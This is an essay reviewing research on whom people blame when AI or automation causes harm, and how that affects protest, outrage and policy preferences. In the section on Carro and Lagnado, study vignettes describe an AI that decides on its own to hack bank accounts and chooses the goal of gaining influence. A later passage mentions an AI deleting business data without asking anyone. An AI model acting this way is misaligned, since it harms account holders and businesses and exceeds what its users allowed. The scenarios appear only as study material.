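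In this model, an antagonist could affect protest by provoking anger. Feelings of injustice predicted collective action more strongly than the judgment that a group was worse off, and anger generally has a target. If people judged a diffuse harm unfair but couldn't get angry at anyone, the model would predict less protest. They could still be loyal to their group and confident in its strength, though, and neither requires an enemy. A larger synthesis that Maximilian Agostini and van Zomeren published in 2021 added moral conviction as a fourth motive. A person may think it wrong in principle for machines to decide who goes to prison, for example, without accusing any particular company.

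Bernd Simon and Bert Klandermans give the opponent a larger role. In *Politicized Collective Identity* (2001), they describe how members of a group come to see themselves as parties to a political struggle by recognizing a shared grievance, blaming an opponent for it, and trying to draw in the rest of society so that bystanders have to take sides. Russians in Latvia followed this course closely. Their organizations held the government responsible for the school policy, and in the summer of 2004 they took schoolchildren to Strasbourg to demonstrate outside the European Parliament. If Simon and Klandermans are right, people who share a hardship but have no opponent can sympathize with one another without forming a political group.

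Van Zomeren and his co-authors found that politicized identity predicted collective action better than identification with a social group alone. This supports Simon and Klandermans' view, but less strongly than it seems to. Researchers often measure politicized identity by asking people how far they identify with a movement or its activists, and people who identify with a movement are already close to joining its protests. The correlation therefore doesn't isolate the effect of having an opponent. That would require comparing people who are equally attached to a movement but differ in whether they have an opponent in mind.

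In the 2008 synthesis, injustice and efficacy predicted action against incidental disadvantages, such as an unwelcome new policy, better than action against structural ones, such as a group's long-standing low status. Identity predicted both. If people came to see their shrinking influence as an ongoing condition rather than a series of new injuries, they might have to rely on a shared identity to keep a protest going. It isn't obvious what identity they would share, since so many of them would also be using AI at work and at home.

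### Does blame come before protest?

All of Javeline's evidence on who protested comes from a single survey, so some protesters may have learned whom to blame from speeches at a demonstration. Javeline was aware of the problem, and her book has a section on how protest influences blame. Clarke takes her analysis to show that blame is at least partly a result of protesting. He adds that sociologists would expect people to get their ideas of who is at fault more from those around them than from studying a complicated issue on their own.

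Blame and protest may also share a cause. People who reported a great deal of interest in politics were almost eight times as likely to strike or protest as people who reported none, according to RFE/RL. Someone who follows politics closely probably has firm views about who is responsible for the country's problems. Javeline considered political interest among her rival explanations, but researchers can adjust only for what a survey's questions capture.

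If protesters learn whom to blame mainly from organizers, the two groups should give similar accounts. Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?*, tested this at 29 demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain between 2009 and 2012. She and her colleagues split the organizers' official texts into separate claims, then looked for those claims in more than 5,000 demonstrators' written answers about why they came and who or what was to blame. When organizers blamed a specific person or organization, such as a minister or a party, about 35 percent of demonstrators blamed the same one. The share was 22 percent for general actors, such as banks or world leaders, and 13 percent for abstract causes, such as the economic system or people's attitudes.

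Demonstrators therefore pick up blame from leaflets more easily when it has a definite target. But Ketelaars surveyed only people who had turned up, so we can't tell from her figures whether naming a culprit increased turnout. Some of the difference may also reflect memory, since a minister's name is easier to recall and write down than a theory of the economy. Even when the accusation was specific, most demonstrators did not repeat it in their answers. In a later article, *Tracing Protest Motives* (2017), Ketelaars argues that newspaper coverage does much to shape people's reasons for protesting. Some protesters probably arrive already blaming a culprit they have read about, which would make blame a cause of their protest, though not one that organizers control.

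At the four environmental demonstrations in her sample, about 40 percent of the accusations in the organizers' texts were against specific people or organizations, nearly the same share as at marches against austerity. Climate change and pollution have as many contributors as almost any harm, but the organizers still found someone to name. People also marched even though these organizers blamed abstract causes more often than the austerity campaigners did (37 percent against 21).

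*Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, which examines beliefs about where the pandemic came from, reviews several studies in which blaming an identifiable person or group could make people angry and eager for retribution, particularly if they assumed that the wrongdoer had acted freely. But people who want a wrongdoer punished will not necessarily protest.

In the health care experiment by Murad and colleagues, stories that named a villain did not make readers more willing on average to take collective action. But the readers already had a culprit in mind, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of giving one to people who had none. A better test would use a harm that few people yet blame on anyone. An organizer could send half of a town a leaflet naming the responsible company and the other half a leaflet describing the same problem as a market trend, then compare how many people from each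 half came to a meeting about it.

Blame can also change without anyone offering a new culprit. In 2016, interviewers in two South African townships asked some residents to recall a successful protest and others to recall a failed one, while a third group wasn't asked to recall any. People who recalled a success became more confident that protest works, and they tended to blame problems such as crime and poor services on broader causes. They were also about 7 percentage points more likely than the third group to choose a march for redistributing wealth over marches with the narrower aims of getting more doctors and nurses or removing corrupt politicians. So confidence in protest may shape blame, as well as the other way round, and it can shift blame toward causes as impersonal as inequality. The residents were choosing among imaginary marches about health care, and nobody checked whether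 they would have gone. Still, even without a reminder of past success, a quarter of them picked the march against inequality, which had a clear demand but accused no one in particular.

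## Are people less angry when a machine does the harm?

People who march against inequality accuse no one in particular, but they can at least assume that people made the choices behind it. Harm done by software is odder. Suppose the mail-order company's software also picked which clerks to dismiss, and picked mostly women. The clerks would know exactly what made the decision, but might doubt that it had anything against women.

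That doubt matters because blame depends a good deal on what people think went on in the mind of whoever did the harm. The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues say that people assign blame by asking whether an agent caused the harm and did so on purpose. If it did, they ask what its reasons were, and if it didn't, they ask whether it had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so. Software can easily be the cause, but the other questions are hard to apply to it. Psychologists who study mind perception, the mental capacities that people see in others, find that people think machines are less able than humans to plan and much less able to feel. Disliking women is partly a feeling, so it is hard to attribute to a program.

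Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame when a machine does harm. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. If nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, it seems unfair to hold anyone to account, and the machine can't be held to account either. Critics reply that whoever builds or uses an unpredictable system chooses to take the risk. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technologies. Psychologists have tested whom people actually blame, which is a separate question.

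### A sexist recruiter and a sexist program

Amazon once developed a program to screen job applications, but it marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the program and said it had never used it. The case seemed to cause less anger than accusations that Walmart had underpaid women and passed them over for promotion. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested whether this pattern, which they called the algorithmic outrage deficit, was general. They also saw reasons to expect the opposite. A program can turn away thousands of applicants where one recruiter might turn away hundreds, and people tend to judge unusual behavior more harshly than common behavior.

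Most of their eight main studies described a fictional firm that hired almost no women as software engineers. An audit traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, in which applications received one to five stars and women systematically received fewer. Some participants read that a human resources (HR) specialist had assigned the stars, and others read that a self-learning algorithm had. In the first study, 230 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the specialist or the algorithm was sexist, disliked women and so on. The specialist averaged 72 and the algorithm 54. Participants also rated the algorithm about twice as objective as the specialist (51 against 25), though it had treated women just as badly.

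The second study measured 770 people's anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination. The average score was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average). Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The gap in outrage disappeared once Bigman and colleagues adjusted for how prejudiced participants thought the specialist or the algorithm was. This fits their explanation that people are less angry at algorithms because they see less prejudice in them, but doesn't prove it, since people who are already angry may be readier to see prejudice.

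The deficit looks real but modest. The second study found no statistically significant difference in outrage among its first 240 people, so the researchers recruited more. Adding participants after a disappointing result can produce false positives, but the researchers registered the extension in advance and the result remained significant after a statistical correction. Five further experiments on race, age and sex discrimination all found less outrage at the algorithm, by between 0.26 and 0.80 standard deviations. The largest gap came from a sample of only 122 people, and the smallest from the most representative sample, about 1,500 people in Britain. People were also far from indifferent, with average outrage of 61 out of 100.

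### The people behind the program

To test the role of motive more directly, Bigman and colleagues varied what participants knew about the people who wrote the software. They asked 783 Americans and Canadians to imagine that a biased recruiter or a biased program had kept qualified women out of engineering jobs at Amazon. Some participants read that the program came from a company founded and managed by men and known for being hostile to women and paying them less. Others read that it came from a company founded and managed by women, with equal pay and as many women programmers as men.

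| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiter | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Program, makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Program from the sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Program from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When participants knew that the programmers were sexist, the outrage deficit disappeared. They thought the program was about as prejudiced as the recruiter and were about as outraged, so people don't always see a machine as innocent. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have been angry at the company and judged its program more harshly as a result. This would matter little to an organizer, because either way people had found someone to be angry at. Gamson's advice to connect large forces to particular people would work here.

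Participants were less outraged when the program came from the egalitarian company than when they knew nothing about its makers, although the damage was the same. This is a problem for organizers because most firms that adopt AI under gradual disempowerment would probably be more like this company than like the sexist one.

Making the program seem more like a person did not increase outrage. In another study, some participants read that the algorithm formed its own tastes and opinions, and others that it was a tool for computing. The humanlike description made the algorithm seem more prejudiced (60 against 46 out of 100), but outrage was 52 in both groups. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people are also more willing to trust and forgive a humanlike machine, which would cancel out the effect of seeing more prejudice in it. If so, perceived motive is only part of the explanation.

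### Does the company escape?

Anger at a program does little good unless it reaches someone who can act on it. In one study, 458 people rated their outrage at the firm's hiring practices. Before they learned of any discrimination, those who had read that the firm used an algorithm were angrier than those who had read that it used a specialist (24 against 11 out of 100). People seem to dislike software screening job applicants. After they learned of the discrimination, outrage was 65 with the algorithm and 60 with the specialist, which is not a significant difference. Outrage had risen less with the algorithm, but the company was no better off.

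When 211 people in one study compared two firms side by side, they judged a discriminating firm slightly less harshly if it used an algorithm instead of a human recruiter. Their ratings of how much the firm deserved blame, punishment and anger averaged 54 with the algorithm and 60 with the human recruiter. They also gave firms less credit for hiring more women when an algorithm led to those hires (42 against 51).

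The largest benefit to the company appeared in a study of legal liability. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing the firm for intentional discrimination. Agreement that the firm was liable averaged 67 when a specialist had rated the applicants and 49 when an algorithm had. But participants had read that such a lawsuit requires proof of discriminatory intent, so some were probably just applying the rule. Automation may protect a firm well against accusations of malice but less well against accusations of carelessness, which require no proof of intent.

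People who are less angry about a harm may still want as much done about it. In a study of 155 employees at five Norwegian technology companies, outrage was a little lower when a program did the harm than when a recruiter did (6.2 against 6.6 out of 7). But support for an apology, an audit and efforts by the company to hire more women did not differ significantly. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference in that support. The gap in outrage was widest among the employees who said they knew most about AI.

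These studies mostly measured onlookers' reactions. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged by an algorithm that discriminated against women, while the drop among women was smaller and just short of statistical significance. Bigman and colleagues had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory. The people most likely to protest are those whose own group is affected, and if the difference holds up, they may be less inclined to excuse the machine.

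### When the machine decides for itself

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, review other studies in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, and blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. The deficit may therefore be limited to wrongs like discrimination, where much of the anger is about an ugly motive, whereas motive hardly matters when a car hits a pedestrian.

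Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments, each with between 50 and about 160 participants from Britain and the United States. In their story, an AI system used by millions of people breaks into hundreds of bank accounts. In the misuse version, the user orders it to do so. In the misalignment version, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides on its own to hack the bank. In another version, the AI also chooses the goal, because it has inferred that money would bring it influence. Participants rated the blame of each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame everyone heavily or no one at all.

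| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

People readily blame an AI that makes its own decisions, and more than they blame the person who set it going, but they blame a human in the same position even more. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a man for money and he decided to hack the bank, his blame averaged 94, against 74 for the AI that had made the same decision. The man scored 87 and the AI 47 for merely carrying out an order to hack. People seem to excuse an AI more readily than a person for following orders, perhaps because they think a person could have refused.

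The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the misuse version, the developer's safety tests had shown that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants' blame ratings averaged 78 for the developer, a little below the user's 88 and far above the AI's 49. They also thought the developer was in the best position to foresee the harm. In the misalignment version, the developer had failed to run adequate safety tests, and participants considered it about as much a cause of the losses as the AI. Including a developer lowered ratings of the user but changed ratings of the AI little.

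Carro and Lagnado conclude that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, since people still held humans responsible even when the AI played the leading part. The results do show that people can still find someone to blame when a capable machine is involved, but they don't settle whether that blame is fair, which is what Matthias and Tigard disagree about. In both versions, the developer had done something wrong that participants could understand without technical knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how they would have judged a developer who ran every test, followed every rule and released a system that did what customers asked of it.

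The last experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the misalignment version, blame averaged 28 for the user, 70 for the model and 79 for the tool. The user had averaged 50 in the earlier experiment with a single AI. Each experiment recruited its own participants, so some of the difference could come from who took part. But if adding machines to the chain does reduce blame for the person at the start, automating a process step by step could make the people involved look less and less responsible, even if their instructions stayed the same.

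### Where blame goes when the machine can't take it

When such a case reaches court, the AI system can't be sued or pay damages under current law. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how jurors might respond. They gave each of 199 Americans two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI. The stories were about a fake kidnapping by scammers with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. Participants divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

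At first, 36 percent of the mock jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One gave 65 percent to an AI that had deleted data without checking with anyone, and thought the company that deployed it deserved no separate blame. This is the clearest case in which blaming the machine reduced the blame on its owner. Another juror reasoned that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to, but still gave it 35 percent.

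When participants could no longer blame the AI, some moved its whole share of the blame to the company. "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden", one wrote. But in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user (31), the victim (23) or both (17). Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage.

How serious the leakage is depends on what one thinks should have happened to the AI's share of the blame. Three participants began with the same division for the leaked manuscript, with 10 percent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. When the AI was removed from the list, one of them added its 15 percent to the company's share. Another scaled everyone up in proportion, which gave the victim 12 percent, the company 47 and the user 41. The third raised the victim to 25 percent and the user to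 45, and lowered the company to 30. If proportional scaling counts as neutral, only 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 percent, show leakage. So most participants neither made a special effort to excuse the company nor singled it out as the party that ought to answer for its machine.

Blame that moves to the user fits what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator nearest to an automated system bears too much of the responsibility for its failures. The clerk who was supposed to check the software's decisions would be an obvious target. Organizing is harder when blame moves to the victim instead, because people who blame themselves are less likely to complain. Blaming victims also costs them money, since American courts commonly reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault.

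The law can make up for some of this. Nguyen and colleagues propose that American legislators make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect full damages from any one of them. A European Union directive that treats software as a product already allows this where several businesses are liable for the same damage. Such a rule would let victims pursue a solvent company however jurors divided the blame, but it wouldn't help victims whom jurors blamed for their own injuries.

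Mock jurors had to make their percentages add up to 100, so they could shift blame but not reduce the total. The hiring and bank studies let people blame everyone less, and some of the blame does seem to have disappeared. Outrage at the biased program was lower, and only participants who knew its makers were sexist made up the difference. If people outside a courtroom behave more like the participants in those studies, some of the anger that a human culprit would have provoked may never be directed at a company, a user or anyone else.

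### Does it matter how people talk about AI?

If journalists keep writing about AI as though it thinks and decides, people might blame the machine more and its makers less. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 Americans between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Before and after some reading, participants read short stories about harms involving AI and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one story, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours. For 718 participants, the reading was neutral articles about chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems, which the researchers had edited to describe the technology in either human or mechanical terms.

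The human terms made no noticeable difference to the rankings, and the statistical evidence favored little or no effect over a meaningful one. Small effects could still build up over years of reading, but the result is consistent with the hiring study in which describing the algorithm as humanlike did not change people's outrage. An organizer probably has little to gain from correcting people who say an AI "decided" something.

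The other 97 participants read articles about the dangers of AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterward, they had a distinctly worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their rankings of users and developers hardly changed. In a single sitting, at least, it was easier to alarm people about AI than to change whom they held responsible for its harms. This is a problem for campaigners who hope that warnings about AI will eventually produce an opponent. However, rankings don't measure the total blame people assign, so these participants might have become angrier at every party without changing the order.

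### From judgments to protest

These experiments measured what participants thought of a short story, usually within minutes of reading it, and did not ask them to act. Workers may think quite differently about automation in their own trade. Van Zomeren's synthesis found a correlation of 0.35 between perceived injustice and collective action. Even if that correlation were entirely due to the effect of anger on action, which is a generous assumption, an outrage deficit of 0.26 to 0.42 standard deviations would reduce people's readiness to act by only about 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations. A movement could lose some marginal supporters as a result, but the effect would be far too small to explain why a whole population did not mobilize.

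The calculation assumes that people already know what has happened to them, as the participants did. They read that an audit had found the discrimination and traced it to its source, and in the bank story investigators had done the same. When software marks down a woman's application, she usually sees only a rejection. She can't be less angry at an algorithm than at a recruiter if she never learns which of them rejected her, or even that she was treated differently.

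## Whom do workers blame when technology takes their jobs?

A worker who loses her job may be wrong about why. Her factory may have closed because shops switched to cheaper Chinese goods, or it may have needed fewer people after the owner bought robots. Her loss is much the same either way, but she has a foreign rival to resent in the first case and a machine in the second. By comparing the two cases, economists and political scientists have come fairly close to observing the same harm with and without a visible opponent.

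Technology is probably a larger cause of job loss than trade. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, point out that trade causes only a minor share of American layoffs. According to one estimate they cite, Chinese imports account for 10 percent of the manufacturing jobs lost during the 2000s, or nearly 20 percent with indirect effects. Yet trade gets much more attention in politics. When interviewers asked Americans in 2016 to name the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

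Researchers collected most of the evidence on these attitudes between 2016 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It shows how Americans thought about robots and older software at the time, and they may think differently about AI now.

### Blaming foreigners for what machines do

The political scientist Nicole Wu suspected that many workers threatened by automation blame immigrants and foreign workers instead. She tested this with the 2016 American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey that asks people to describe their work. She matched 2,652 workers to detailed occupations, then used published estimates of how likely computers were to take over each one. Court clerks, for example, face a much higher risk than fashion designers.

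Workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration. This held after Wu controlled for their education, income, party, nationalism and attitudes to other ethnic groups, as well as imports in their industry and the number of immigrants in their district. The risk of automation made no significant difference to their views on offshoring (moving work abroad), perhaps because 70 percent of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it.

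Some of these workers may have had good reason to fear trade as well as machines. Wu therefore repeated the analysis for people such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, whose jobs hardly compete with imports. Within this group, those at higher risk of automation were also more hostile to trade and immigration, and the difference was roughly as large as in the whole sample or larger. This is a better test for trade than for immigration, since immigrants do work in restaurants.

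Wu infers whom people blamed from the policies they wanted. But a server who expects machines to take some of the jobs in her trade might want fewer immigrants competing for the rest without being confused about what is causing the job losses. The pattern also depends on whether workers still have jobs. Employed people in heavily automated occupations were no more hostile to immigration than others, and were friendlier to trade. Wu suggests that they had survived automation and perhaps gained from it. Among unemployed people, those whose last job had been more automated favored more protection.

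Politicians have reasons to encourage voters to blame foreigners. As Wu explains, immigrants and foreign workers are an identifiable group that seems to be gaining at voters' expense, and a wall or a tariff (a tax on imports) sounds like a simple remedy. Politicians would have a harder time persuading voters that efficiency is bad for them. In a 2011 survey, only 6.9 percent of Americans thought more emphasis on developing technology would be bad. People also tend to think their own jobs are safe from technology. In 2016, two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of today's human work within fifty years, but four-fifths thought their own jobs would still exist.

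In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) counted at least 528 tweets by Donald Trump up to April 2020 that contained "trade" or "tariff", and 29 that contained "automation", "robot" or "technology". The count is crude, because a tweet about technology need not concern jobs, but the difference is about eighteenfold. Trump's voters heard far more from him about trade than about automation, though both contributed to their troubles.

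Chaudoin and Mangini doubt that voters are simply mistaken. They think many voters are economic nationalists, who want their country to produce for itself. Such voters can agree on limiting imports but are divided about limiting automation, because the United States develops and exports the technology, and regulating it would hurt an industry they are proud of. A politician looking for a popular grievance would then choose trade over automation even if every voter understood the economics.

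### The same layoffs with different causes

Di Tella and Rodrik varied the cause of a job loss and kept the loss the same. In the summer of 2018 they recruited 5,685 Americans online and showed them a news story about a garment plant with 900 workers. A control group read only about the plant's plans for the year. Everyone else read that the plant was about to close, leaving many workers unemployed and forcing the rest to take lower-paid jobs. Depending on the version, the company's spokesman blamed new technology, falling demand, mistakes by management or the transfer of production abroad, to France in one version and Cambodia in two.

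Participants then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial assistance to workers who lost their jobs, or restrict imports of garments. In the control group, 9 percent chose import restrictions and 70 percent chose assistance. Among those who read about a closure, 20 percent chose import restrictions and 69 percent chose assistance.

The stories about trade raised support for import restrictions two to three times as much as the stories about technology or falling demand. Changing only the country, from France to Cambodia, raised support by six percentage points. But even participants who read that machines or weak demand had caused the closure became more likely to want import restrictions, which would not have addressed either cause. This fits Wu's suspicion of misdirected blame, though tariffs may simply have been the most familiar way to protect a factory.

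People responded differently to the version in which management had made mistakes, the only one with an obvious culprit inside the company. They became more likely to want assistance for the workers, but hardly more likely to want import restrictions. Di Tella and Rodrik think they did not want to help the managers who had caused the trouble, since a tariff protects employers as well as employees.

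None of the three options would have restrained automation or penalized the company. A participant who was angry at the owners for buying the machines had no way to express that anger, so the experiment may have made technology look more acceptable than participants thought it was.

Chaudoin and Mangini did ask people about limiting automation. In September and October 2020, 3,154 Americans read about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. Depending on the version, the jobs had gone to workers abroad, workers in other American states, American technology or foreign technology. Participants rated from 0 to 100 their support for higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars, and limits on replacing workers with automation.

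Support for the three measures together averaged about 182 out of 300 when the jobs had moved to another state, and nearly 10 points more when they had moved abroad. When either kind of technology had taken the jobs, support was within 3 points of the figure for another state, a difference too small to be reliable. So people reacted about as mildly to losing jobs to a robot as to losing them to workers elsewhere in the United States. If automation were easy to accept because no human rival gained the jobs, people should have reacted more strongly to the American workers than to the robot.

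The origin of the technology affected which measures people preferred. When the technology was American, limits on automation made up 28 percent of a typical participant's total support, the lowest share in any version, and unemployment benefits made up about 40 percent. When it was foreign, the share for limits on automation rose by 2.3 percentage points and the share for benefits fell by 2.1. These small shifts are consistent with economic nationalism, but they may also reflect that a foreign company is easier to treat as an opponent. Only 63 percent of participants could identify the cause of the layoffs at the end of the survey, so the effect on attentive participants may be larger.

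### Learning that a machine was responsible

In three survey experiments, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about automation's threat to American jobs. *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit 2022) reports that this corrected their views on how great the threat was but did not change their preferences on redistribution, immigration or trade. So even if workers misplace blame because they don't know what machines are doing to jobs, telling them may not change the policies they want.

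Ladreit's own experiment isolates the effect of knowing the cause of a layoff. In August and September 2022 she surveyed 2,977 Americans, selected to match the population in age, race, income and other respects. All of them read about a food manufacturer laying off 20 percent of its workers. Some were not told why, and others learned that machines would do part of the work. Di Tella and Rodrik's control group had read about no layoffs, so their results combine a reaction to job loss with a reaction to its cause.

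Learning that machines were the cause made almost no difference to average support for policy responses. Ladreit measured support for helping workers through retraining and financial assistance, for taxing and regulating firms, and for restricting imports and immigration. Average support for each changed by less than 0.04 standard deviations. The study was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.13, so she can rule out a sizable average reaction but not a very small one.

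Ladreit found two likely reasons. First, readers considered the job losses no more unfair when they knew that machines had caused them. They were also 4.2 percentage points more likely, from a base of 35.7 percent, to say that firms are justified in replacing people with robots that do better work at lower cost. Second, they became more worried about technology's effect on American workers in general, but not about their own jobs.

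Other experiments have had mixed results. Ladreit mentions a later study by Wu in which a story about automation did not change average views on trade and immigration but increased support for restricting how companies use new technology. People may therefore be more willing to oppose machines when offered a policy aimed at machines. The closest option in Ladreit's survey was a general one about regulating how firms operate.

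One group in Ladreit's study, people who said that a robot had once taken their job, seems to support the idea of misdirected blame. Among readers who didn't know the cause of the layoffs, this group was more favorable than others to restricting immigration (by 0.42 standard deviations) and to tariffs (by 0.27). Among readers told that machines were the cause, the gaps were only 0.16 and 0.17 and were not statistically significant. Ladreit concludes that misperceptions about the cause of job losses explain part of the hostility to foreigners that follows automation.

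The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. People who said a robot had replaced them can hardly have been mistaken about their own case, though they may have guessed wrongly about the layoffs in the story. A gap that is statistically significant in one group but not in another may be about the same size in both, especially if the second group is small. Among those who said a foreign worker had replaced them, the link with support for immigration restrictions was as strong when the story attributed the layoffs to machines as when it gave no cause.

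Automation can affect politics without making people angry at machines. Researchers have linked a higher risk of automation to support for radical right parties in 11 West European countries. If Wu is right, much of that support came from people blaming the wrong cause.

### Robots, imports and turnout

People who blame no one may also withdraw from politics. The working paper *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) compared voting in American counties between 2000 and 2016. Some counties were in areas whose industries had installed many robots, and others in areas whose industries faced heavy competition from China. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced average annual household income per adult by $571, and the same increase in exposure to Chinese imports reduced it by $762.

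Simply comparing areas with more and less exposure to robots might mislead, because weaker unions, for example, could lead firms to buy robots and also make workers less politically active. Chugunova and her co-authors therefore estimated each area's exposure from the spread of robots in the same industries in five European countries, since American politics could hardly have influenced that spread. They estimated exposure to Chinese imports in a similar way, using the imports of eight other rich countries.

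Turnout in presidential elections fell by about 0.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure to robots. Chinese imports had no significant effect on presidential turnout and may have increased turnout in House elections. The researchers estimate that robots reduced the number of votes by about a million in each eight-year period. This effect is larger than job losses alone would suggest. Economists had earlier calculated that one more robot per thousand workers eliminated about 6 jobs, while the researchers associate the same increase with about 13 fewer voters.

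Survey data from more than 9,000 people show a similar pattern. For each standard deviation increase in their likely occupation's exposure to robots, people were about 12 percentage points less likely to have voted in the last presidential election. Because some people may have changed jobs after a robot replaced them, the researchers predicted each person's occupation from characteristics such as age, education and their father's work. The measure may therefore partly reflect class background, although the researchers adjusted for age, schooling, gender and income.

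This is the best evidence that a harm without a foreign rival can make people less active, not just less angry. But the decline is small, at half a percentage point, and a worker who stops voting may still join a strike. Something other than a missing opponent could also explain the decline. Areas exposed to robots had fewer and cheaper political advertisements, and these were more likely to discuss unemployment caused by trade. Campaigns may have lost voters by neglecting their real problem, or they may have spent less where they expected low turnout.

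### No one to oppose, or nothing to be done?

In an earlier version of the working paper, *Robots, China and Polls*, Chugunova, Juanmarti and colleagues (2021) showed 835 Americans a story about layoffs at a manufacturing plant. The cause was either labor-saving technology, competition from countries such as China, or a reorganization by management. Participants then said whether anyone could have prevented the layoffs and, if so, who.

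| Cause of the layoffs | "The layoffs are inevitable" | The federal government could have prevented them |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 49.5% | 6% |
| Reorganization | 36.8% | 3% |
| Foreign trade | 30.3% | 21% |

These answers suggest that people may know which company bought the machines but think it was entitled to buy them and that no government could have stopped it. Ladreit's finding that readers are more likely to think firms justified supports the point about entitlement. Wu also cites a 1983 report by an American government agency, which found that unions most often responded to new technology with "willing acceptance". Their opposition tended to disappear once leaders believed that members would be unharmed or properly compensated.

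The reorganization story helps separate the explanations because it had human decision-makers and no machine. Even fewer people thought the federal government could have prevented those layoffs than layoffs caused by technology. Trade stands out, probably because people know that governments can tax imports. A foreign rival gives people both someone to resent and a policy that would hurt that rival. When voters demand tariffs, it is hard to tell whether the resentment or the available policy matters more.

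Belief that the government is powerless can't be the whole explanation, though. Before some participants read about automation, Ladreit told them that the World Bank had ranked the American government among the most effective in the world. This raised the share who thought well of the government's performance by about five percentage points, but did not increase support for any of the policies in her study. The less than 10 percent of participants who had considered the government very efficient before the experiment became less favorable to intervention when they learned that machines were to blame. Still, someone can think a government efficient in general and doubt that it can hold back automation.

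People still saw a role for politics. In the 2021 experiment, only 9 percent of those who read about technology wanted the government to do nothing, compared with 5 percent of those who read about trade. The technology readers also agreed more strongly that the problem received too little political attention (5.36 against 5.06 on a seven-point scale). Many of them recommended that the workers retrain. They seem to have wanted public help with the effects of a change they didn't expect anyone to stop.

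On balance, the perceived legitimacy of replacing workers and the lack of an obvious remedy explain these results better than the absence of an opponent does. Every story about technology included a company that had decided to replace its workers, but readers mostly did not treat the company as an opponent. The outrage deficit may contribute, but the experiments on algorithms concerned discrimination, which people consider wrong whoever commits it, whereas replacing workers to cut costs is lawful and familiar, and many people think it sensible.

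An organizer who only names the company may therefore achieve little. The clerks at the mail-order company would also have to convince their neighbors that the directors had a reasonable alternative, such as keeping staff to check the software's decisions, and that some authority could require it. Gradual disempowerment poses the same problem, since firms that adopt AI for ordinary commercial reasons would be doing what most of Ladreit's readers expected of them.

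People seem to think that someone should help laid-off workers even when they excuse the cause of the layoffs. Of Ladreit's participants who didn't know the cause, 84 percent said that firms should probably or definitely be responsible for helping the workers. More than 70 percent said the same of the government, 64 percent of the workers themselves and 56 percent of charities and similar groups. Learning that machines were the cause didn't change the figure for firms and raised the government's responsibility only slightly.

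### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

In August 2025, 71 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos pollsters they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. That figure can't be compared with the three answers about technology in 2016, because the 2025 pollsters asked about AI directly. It also doesn't show whom people held responsible. Americans already expected machines to take over a great deal of work in 2016, and Ladreit's readers worried about other people's jobs in 2022 without asking for new policies.

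The more important change would be if people thought their own jobs were at risk. Robots mainly replaced middle-wage workers in routine jobs, but AI can also do some of the work of programmers and other professionals. These people may find it harder to maintain the self-confidence that Wu and Ladreit describe. AI could also give politicians a foreign opponent. Chaudoin and Mangini predict that if more of the technology comes from China and other countries, economic nationalists will want limits on automation, including automation that American firms develop.

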